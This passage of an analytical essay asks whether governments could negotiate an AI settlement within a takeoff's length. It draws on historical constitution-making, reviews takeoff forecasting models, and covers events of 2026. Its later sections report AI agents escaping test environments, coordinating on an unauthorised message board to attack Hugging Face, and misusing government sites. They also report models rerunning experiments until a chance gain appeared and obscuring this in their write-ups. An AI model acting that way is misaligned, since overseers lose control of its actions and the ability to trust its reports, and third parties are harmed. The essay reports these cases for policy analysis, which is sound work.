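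Many of the opposition groups wanted a reformed and independent East Germany, or at least a gradual union of equals. The draft was supposed to give the country democratic institutions of its own and something to bring to any negotiation with West Germany.

East Germany weakened faster than the Round Table could draft a new constitution. Around 2,000 people a day left for the West in January 1990, and the government was losing control of the economy and the security services. On 28 January the parties brought the election forward by seven weeks, to 18 March. In early February West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Kohl, offered talks on a currency union. This gave voters a concrete alternative to reforming their own state, and nobody at the Round Table had the means to match it.

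The Round Table met for the last time on 12 March with the draft unfinished. It asked the working group to complete the text and proposed a referendum for 17 June. In the election on 18 March, the Alliance for Germany, which Kohl supported and which campaigned for rapid unification, won 48% of the vote. The civic groups that had led the autumn protests ran together as Alliance 90 and won less than 3%.

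The working group presented its constitution on 4 April, four months after starting work. The new parliament debated the draft on 26 April and narrowly declined even to refer it to its committees. The East and West German governments signed a treaty on economic and currency union on 18 May, and it took effect on 1 July. In August the East German parliament voted to join the Federal Republic, and East Germany ceased to exist on 3 October.

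West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, was written in 1949 as a provisional document for a divided country, and it allowed unification by two routes. Under Article 23, other parts of Germany could join and accept the existing text. Under Article 146, the Basic Law would lapse when the German people freely adopted a new constitution. Using Article 146 would have meant a constitutional negotiation between the two states, while Article 23 needed little more than a vote and a treaty. East Germany's economy was failing and Soviet consent might not last, so speed was a strong argument for Article 23.

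Germany's unification treaty left some constitutional questions for later and recommended that the legislature consider amendments within two years. A joint commission of the two houses of parliament worked on them in 1992 and 1993, which led to modest changes in 1994 but no new constitution. By then the East Germans had no state to negotiate for them, so anything they hoped to gain from a second stage depended on institutions in which they were a minority.

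Of the four cases, this is the closest to an AI settlement overtaken by events. The drafters made no serious procedural mistake and took only four months, but the balance of power their work depended on didn't last that long. The German case is much more benign, though, because East Germans voted for the outcome that overtook the draft, whereas a country that fell behind in AI might get no vote on what happened next.

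### What the deadlines did

Davies reports that experts at a 2014 workshop in Edinburgh could not agree whether longer or shorter deadlines work better. The case histories suggest that a deadline's length matters less than who benefits if it passes.

In South Africa, nobody could expect to do much better by missing the deadline. In Iraq, missing it would have led to new elections, which would probably have given the Sunni Arabs more seats. Rightly or not, Shia and Kurdish leaders suspected the Sunni negotiators of wanting this, which gave them a reason to finish without them. Nepal's first assembly could extend its own deadline, so for two years the parties lost little by missing it. When the Supreme Court finally made the deadline binding, missing it meant that the assembly would be dissolved, but the parties could still hope to do better in the next election.

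Zulueta-Fülscher recommends that interim constitutions set out procedures for a missed deadline as well as the deadline itself. Iraq's interim constitution provided for both an extension and a dissolution, but the assembly used neither, so having procedures is not enough. South Africa's fallback would also have preserved existing work, because a failed vote would have sent the draft to experts, then to the voters, and only then to a new assembly.

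East Germany's drafters did not control when the election and the currency union happened, and giving themselves until 1991 would not have delayed either. Similarly, a deadline written into governments' agreement on AI would not stop a rival's progress from overtaking the negotiations unless the first stage also restrained that progress.

### Which steps had to wait for consent

The table divides each history into three periods, measured in months. The first begins with agreement on the interim text or, for East Germany, with the creation of the working group. Iraq's first period runs until the Sunni Arab members joined the committee, and Nepal's includes the gap between its two assemblies.

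| Country | Choosing and assembling the drafters | Drafting and bargaining | Review, ratification and entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 6 | 24 | 9 |
| Iraq | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| Nepal | 36 | 68 | Under 1 |
| East Germany | 0 | 4 | Never adopted |

The middle column combines drafting and bargaining, because people do both at the same time. The two are easiest to separate in Nepal. If most chapters existed by early 2010, more than five of the eight and a half years after the interim constitution went to disputes, elections and changes of government that no drafting team could have settled. The two are harder to separate in South Africa. Its assembly spent much of the two years consulting the public, and more staff could have sorted the submissions faster. But some parties were still holding back concessions in the last days, and they might have done the same if the deadline had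 been a year earlier.

Skilled labour would have helped most with legal review and with uneven preparation. South Africa's Constitutional Court received about 2,500 pages of objections and supporting argument in its first review and took eight weeks after the hearings to give judgment. More researchers might have saved some of that time, though the objectors also needed time to read the text and prepare their case. In Iraq, the Sunni Arab team lacked a coherent constitutional position until August, and the United Nations had no list of experts ready to send. Good lawyers working with the Sunni negotiators from February could have given them a position to bargain from by July. AI could plausibly do some of this work.

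Iraq's longest delays had other causes. The elected parties took three months to divide cabinet posts, and more than five months passed before Sunni Arabs sat on the committee. Even with a finished draft, the Sunni negotiators would have had to persuade their own supporters that federalism did not mean partition. Morrow's evidence from the Shia community suggests that such persuasion takes months of public argument.

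East Germany is the one case where quicker drafting could have changed the order of events. A text finished in early January would have come before Kohl's currency offer and before the parties moved the election. But it would still have needed approval, and neither the Round Table nor the old parliament had a real electoral mandate. The drafters would probably have had to wait for the same election that ended their project.

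## Forecasting models: how many months a takeoff might leave

A two-stage settlement depends at least as much on how long the takeoff lasts as on when it starts, though forecasts of AI progress get most of their attention for their dates. If governments start negotiating only when a six-month takeoff begins, they have six months, whether it begins in 2027 or 2035. Published estimates of the takeoff's length range from a few months to decades. The most detailed model's developers have thought it more likely than not that the takeoff would last under three years, the typical length of a second stage alone.

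### *AI 2027* and its grading

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of a fast takeoff. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the quantities they could measure were moving at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. If that continued, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year and a half. By August the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, had raised its estimate to 70–90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. By the same arithmetic, the takeoff would last 13 to 17 months.

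That arithmetic is weak evidence about takeoff length. The grades cover measures such as revenue and computing power in the years before a takeoff, but a takeoff is fast only if AI progress starts to speed up further AI progress. The measure closest to that feedback is how much AI speeds up software research, and in August it lagged well behind the others. Part of the lag arose because the group lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

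### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a range of outcomes instead of a single story. It simulates a leading AI company's progress many times, varying the uncertain quantities, and divides that progress into three stages.

The first stage is the automation of coding. It ends with the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version started from the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The forecasters extended this trend and guessed how long a task an Automated Coder would have to manage. They then adjusted for slower growth in computing power and staff, for the help AI already gives to AI research, and for the possibility that each doubling of task length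 comes more easily than the one before. Changing this final adjustment alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

In the second stage, AI acquires what the forecasters call research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. A company with unlimited programmers would still have limited computing power for experiments, so it would gain most from choosing better experiments. The stage ends when AI becomes what the forecasters call a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all AI research without people. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding has sped up research, how good AI's taste already is, and how quickly it improves.

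After that, AI improves itself. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even with no extra computing power. Suppose the first doubling takes three months. If each one takes 30% less time than the last, roughly what the forecasters assumed for *AI 2027*, five doublings take about eight months. If each takes 20% more time than the last, which is the newer model's median case when only taste improves, five doublings take 22 months.

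In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster. The rest of the simulations could still reach superintelligence because computing power keeps growing, but they usually took longer. Superintelligence here means AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. The model mainly tracks skill at AI research, and its authors call the conversion from that skill to general ability very rough.

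### The authors' own intervals

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo both adjusted the model's results toward a faster takeoff. With Lifland's parameters in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His median was about two years, compared with about five in the model. Kokotajlo's median, after a similar adjustment, was about a year and a half.

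In August 2026 both again expected a faster takeoff than the model did. Brendan Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, adjusted the model's takeoff lengths in both directions. Halstead's forecast runs from the Automated Coder to AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Halstead capped each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal odds, so at least half of the runs had to finish within five years. Each run also had a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for steps in real research that a simple model might miss.

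Lifland used his judgement to shorten his median from five years to two. His reasons are sensible, but nobody has data on how much automated chip design would shorten a takeoff, and an equally careful forecaster could have settled on three or four years.

### The August 2026 revision

The forecasters had grown uneasy about relying on task length, since nobody knows what length of task an AI would have to complete to count as an Automated Coder. In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when one would arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that seems plausible for a company with an Automated Coder. The other, which got the most weight, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

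The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

uplift after *t* months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date in spring 2028.

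The result is sensitive to the inputs. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would shorten the wait to 15 months. Kokotajlo also took an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and starting from that figure would lengthen the wait to nearly four years.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. I give the agreement less weight, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. They acknowledge that they may have leaned towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simplified uplift results before settling on inputs.

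The more important change for takeoff length was to count training time. When researchers find a better algorithm, the company has to train a model with it before that model can speed up further research. The earlier version left out this delay. It makes little difference when improvements arrive over years, but in a very fast takeoff the next discovery may come before the company has finished training a model with the last one. Training time then limits how quickly improvements can follow one another, which makes very short takeoffs less likely. The change came out of the group's research for *AI 2040: Plan A*, its proposal for slowing AI down.

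The group also said its forecasts assume that AI moves as fast as is technically feasible and that no government or company deliberately slows down. They therefore can't be used to predict how long a takeoff would last under an agreement meant to slow it.

### The November update

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. If both forecasts are right, the two milestones have at least a one-in-three chance of arriving less than about thirteen months apart.

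The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the overall acceleration could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

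Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress that much by November. The forecasters responded partly by keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. But when something that unlikely happens, the model may be wrong, and the few runs that match may be a poor guide to what comes next. The forecasters looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't need those runs, mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

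Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied the automation of AI research, while people who expect a slow takeoff mostly doubt the step after that. AI that excels at AI research may still need data from other fields to outperform experts there, and collecting it could take a long time. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, estimates the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but expects one to lead quickly to superintelligence by building better AI.

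Tadepalli is right that the new evidence bears much more on when a takeoff starts than on how long it lasts. But an earlier start by itself makes a settlement harder, because it leaves governments less time to prepare.

### Davidson and Houlden's three parameters

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model only what happens after AI has automated AI research. At their starting point, a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant, so all further progress comes from better software.

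Their first parameter is the initial speed-up, meaning how much faster software improves once the automated researchers start work. The estimates range from 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. A 900-fold increase in research labour speeds up progress by much less than 900-fold because the researchers have to share the same computing power for experiments. The evidence includes a survey of just five AI researchers, who estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster.

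Returns to software research, written *r*, determine whether progress then accelerates or slows. Each doubling of software efficiency takes

2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the one before, where *p* reflects how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel and when labour grows without more computing power. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Davidson and Houlden put it between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance of acceleration. To see the effect, take *p* as 0.3. With *r* at 1.2, twenty doublings cut the doubling time in half. With *r* at 0.8, they nearly triple it.

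The remaining parameter is how far software is from the limits of efficiency. Software cannot improve forever on fixed hardware, and the model lowers *r* as the limit approaches. Davidson and Houlden guess that efficiency could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. This is the part of the model they are least sure of.

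The results are the chances of squeezing a given amount of ordinary AI progress into a short period:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| Ten years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

The scenario behind the 60% figure requires surprisingly little acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress and computing power the other half. An eightfold software speed-up that merely held steady for a year would therefore yield four years of ordinary progress. Compressing ten years of progress into one is much harder, because the returns have to stay high and the limits must be far away.

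It took three years of ordinary progress to get from GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, to the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden expect a jump of that size, starting from AI that matches top human researchers, to produce AI well beyond humans in many fields. Such AI may fall short of the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, which helps explain why they give a 60% chance to the jump happening within a year, while Lifland gives 30% to reaching superintelligence in that time. Davidson and Houlden give roughly a 20% chance to a takeoff faster than the *AI 2027* authors' median.

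The model assumes constant computing power, which makes its estimates cautious. But it also assumes that nobody pauses to understand a new system, check its safety or consider legal risk, which has the opposite effect. Davidson and Houlden tried another version that counts retraining time and reached the same broad conclusion. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

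### The case for a slower transition

METR's simpler model, by Thomas Kwa, has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In it, people do the tasks AI cannot, and that work limits the pace of research. If AI handles a fraction *f* of the tasks, effective labour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), so automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. But research also needs computing power, so its pace rises by less than labour does. If the pace grows with roughly the fourth root of labour, which is within Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour only about triples it.

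Kwa's median date for 99% automation is around 2032. He doesn't report how long the transition would take, but his assumptions imply that going from 50% to 99% automation would take about 2.7 to 7.5 years at the growth rates he assumes for January 2026. Automation would itself speed up progress and shorten that time.

The transition looks gradual in Kwa's model, which deliberately excludes the main causes of a sudden one. In the model, AI never automates everything, and research taste is not a separate skill that can improve past the human level. Kwa says the model forecasts when AI research becomes automated, and that the takeoff afterwards could be faster. The model is therefore better evidence that governments might see automation coming than that they would have years once it was complete.

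In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht argues that superintelligence will arrive years after human-level AI, because businesses will be slow to adopt human-level systems, new data centres take time to build, and the last steps may need scientific breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. He presents this gap as a plausible assumption and does not calculate it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly.

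The usual reply is that an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt AI. Davidson and Houlden's estimates don't depend on new data centres either. Slow adoption is a stronger reason to expect power to shift slowly. If a lead in AI matters only once factories, armies and government offices have changed how they work, other countries could keep some leverage for years after a company in one country builds superintelligence. But some advantages, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, take effect much sooner.

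The recent record also gives some reason to distrust slow forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. None of these predictions were about how long a takeoff lasts, so they are at best indirect evidence against Leicht.

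He expects the years after human-level AI to bring mass unemployment, frightened governments and institutions that cannot keep up. A longer takeoff would give negotiators more months, but they might get less done in each because of this disruption.

### A three-year second stage in three takeoffs

Suppose the first stage takes one year, which is quick, since South Africa's took about four. Suppose the second takes three years, the median for completed interim constitutions. The whole settlement then takes four years. The table compares this with the time before superintelligence, assuming that the temporary rules do not slow AI.

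| Length of takeoff | Talks start when the takeoff starts | Talks start two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3.5 years short | 1.5 years short |
| Two years | 2 years short | Just enough |
| Ten years | 6 years to spare | 8 years to spare |

If talks wait for an Automated Coder, a six-month takeoff ends before they produce even temporary rules, and a two-year takeoff leaves one year for a negotiation that takes three. Starting talks two years before the Automated Coder would leave enough time in a two-year takeoff, but no margin for a missed deadline. A six-month takeoff would require starting three and a half years before. If the first stage took as long as South Africa's, talks would have to start five years before the Automated Coder for a two-year takeoff and six and a half years before for a six-month one.

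Having the temporary rules ready in advance helps, but not enough by these estimates. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of an Automated Coder. Even if a three-year second stage began the day the Automated Coder appeared, it would more likely than not finish too late.

A head start also depends on choosing a marker that comes early enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. In METR's simpler model, that could come several years before near-complete automation, which would be enough time to rescue many settlements. But Kwa thought AI might already be doing between a quarter and a half of the work in January 2026, so governments may have little time to agree on the marker before AI passes it. If Lifland and colleagues are right about a Superhuman AI Researcher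 arriving in 2027, talks that started in December 2026 would begin at most thirteen months before it does.

### Milestones and bargaining power

The table uses superintelligence as the deadline, but bargaining power could run out earlier or later. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capability from a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A country could lose its bargaining power well before that point if a rival government still controlled the AI.

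The AI Futures Model follows the leading company, so its milestones don't show how far behind other companies are. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the American ones by about seven months. If that gap held through a six-month takeoff, the United States would have superintelligence a month before China had an Automated Coder. In a ten-year takeoff, a seven-month gap would leave the two countries at nearly the same level throughout.

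A leader that automates its research first could pull further ahead, or theft could close the gap overnight. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Two governments with the same system would still have a reason to bargain, but they might have only months to do so.

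## Observation: the pace of AI and of official responses in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the best AI agent could complete 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%. Over the same thirteen months, governments produced a lawsuit, several plans and a joint declaration that set no deadlines. Comparing these dates gives a rough check, without relying on a model of takeoff, on whether a political settlement could keep up with AI.

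### Freelance work and network attacks

The freelance scores come from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which gives AI agents real paid projects and counts how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 41.3%. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 17.9% for the previous version and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the release nearly doubled the previous best score in the table.

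This index probably exaggerates the overall pace, because it shows one of the largest jumps in the table. The new version rose only from 83.5% to 89.3% on a test of computer use, where little room for improvement remained. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still beat it at business workflows. Freelance projects, unlike many jobs, also come with a clear brief and a finished product. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November trial in which the research group gave Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own work. None of the models met the group's standard for an employee.

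Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which depends less on the choice of test. It found that the best score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. Fable 5.2 then scored 174, five points above the previous record, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 a week later, but two models are too few to show that the trend has steepened.

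The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures their ability to hack, a skill with more direct military uses. It builds simulated computer networks and checks whether a model can take them over without human help. One of these, a company network, takes 32 steps to capture. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to capture it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version succeeded in six of ten and also captured a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had been able to take over. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon captured the company network too. The institute concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

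On 1 December the institute published results for its hardest network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both models captured the network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The conditions favoured the models because nobody was defending the network, their safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

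The institute used different networks in April and December, so the results do not give a growth rate. Still, in about eight months models went from sometimes beating a small, weakly defended network to reliably beating a hardened one. Hacking can give an advantage before AI is more widely adopted.

### Evidence on automated AI research

Rising scores do not show that AI is improving itself. In the AI Futures Model, self-improvement requires research taste as well as automated coding. Two studies in 2026 tested something close to research taste.

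Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the central questions of two papers. The models could not have memorised the answers because the papers were unpublished. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The graders may have undervalued answers that differed from their own.

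*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that is easier to score. The researchers chose a recent training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked two models that had never seen it to invent something as good. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and after correcting for that and for results outside the rules, the researchers put the figure at 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

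Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, and their write-ups obscured this. People therefore had to check everything, which offsets some of the time that automation saves.

Newer models could not match the human method's results, even though they had probably seen the method in training. Fable 5 also failed to match them when the researchers gave it the original paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. Kirgis and colleagues are more positive about engineering, perhaps because getting an experiment to run is easier than getting a method to work.

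The two studies cover only three research problems, and companies have since released stronger models. The studies also do not contradict METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work, because a laboratory can move much faster when AI writes the code and runs the experiments, even if people still choose which experiments to run. On this evidence, AI had sped up research by late 2026 but had not taken it over. However, Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and models may soon pass tests that they failed in October.

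In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, well below many outside estimates. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments.

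His evidence includes pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to do tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The later training, called reinforcement learning, produced most of the difference in scores.

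This evidence doesn't show how many of the better algorithms came from AI and how many from people, but it does mean that a government watching for larger training runs could miss a large advance. Governments may also see advances late. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anyone judging by public models in early December would therefore have underestimated how far AI had advanced.

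### Company pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training, but the date is uncertain. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the pause on 18 August, about a month after the break-in. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) puts it in July. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026) also gives the August date and describes a two-week pause covering only some reinforcement learning.

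OpenAI's next pause came much faster, within five days of the incident that prompted it. On 20 September an agent with a search task found a gap in the filtering around its test environment and reached a public chatbot. An automatic monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause in training and evaluation from that day until 1 October. Condon's account implies that the company decided to pause only on the 25th, hours after it disclosed that other agents had misused government websites.

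OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks but, in the words of OpenAI's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) places the decision in a wider industry push to slow down. Yet by 17 November, seven weeks later, Epoch AI was publishing test results for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was level with the best model in the world.

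That summer, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped the test environment. According to the Beijing newspaper, two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei still considers a full stop to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic could still make progress during the delay, since reinforcement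 learning can raise capabilities a great deal without new pretraining. But Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects, some of them from reinforcement learning. This may slow its progress more than the delay in pretraining does.

These episodes show that a company can stop quickly when its own leaders decide to. They are weaker evidence that companies would stop for as long as a negotiation takes. OpenAI's condition for restarting in September was better safeguards, which it arranged in days. A political condition, such as agreement between two governments, could take years to meet.

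A joint pause would also be harder. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of coordinating one with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) expected agreement to be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic did each pause afterwards, but they made those decisions separately and months apart.

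### Government responses

Public authorities took longer, partly because companies were slow to inform them. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, about three months later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

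On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which had happened four months earlier. The state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A lawsuit can punish past conduct and may deter more of it, but a judgment could take years.

The US federal government mostly chose not to act. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked it to support an international effort to pace AI development. In September, President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers and to coordinate on safety. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. The two governments that matter most for a settlement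 had agreed to talk about risks, but one of them had publicly rejected the restraint that a first stage would need.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

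Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). If they met that deadline, the framework would be ready by November 2027. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably exist by the end of 2027.

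Britain has a similar timetable. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks among the compact's aims. In September a parliamentary committee had called for a British AI law. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes sense for a technology built mostly abroad, but domestic rules must then wait for the slower international process.

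The table sets out the intervals that the dates allow us to measure.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's escape at OpenAI, 20 September | Pause in training | Five days at most |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | OpenAI's first pause, if it began in August | About a month |
| Medicare breach, June | Australian government informed, September | About three months |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | California's lawsuit, 16 November | About four months |
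| Guterres's request, 23 November | Date by which he wants a framework | One year |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to governments. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop training, while the Paris Call needed sixteen signatories. The Paris Call also has no clear starting date, since nobody has shown that a particular incident led to it. The record does support the claim that companies could halt their own work within days and that governments needed months to produce even non-binding texts.

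The record of 2026 is a much weaker guide to how governments would act in an emergency. Most of these governments did not behave as though they were in one, and Trump considers fears about AI overblown. Governments can move faster when leaders believe disaster is close. The United States and the Soviet Union found a way out of the Cuban missile crisis in thirteen days. But they settled a narrow question, the removal of particular missiles, and both could see what the danger was. A comparable AI emergency might produce a quick freeze, which would be a short first stage, but nothing in the record suggests it would also produce quick agreement on lasting terms.

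### How long a leader could pause alone

Without a joint agreement, a country or company that stops has only as long as its lead before rivals catch up. Amodei wrote in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" for that reason, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The AI Futures Project's estimate of seven months falls within his 6-to-12-month range.

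Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its former pace, while its rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after

*L* / (1 − *s*) months.

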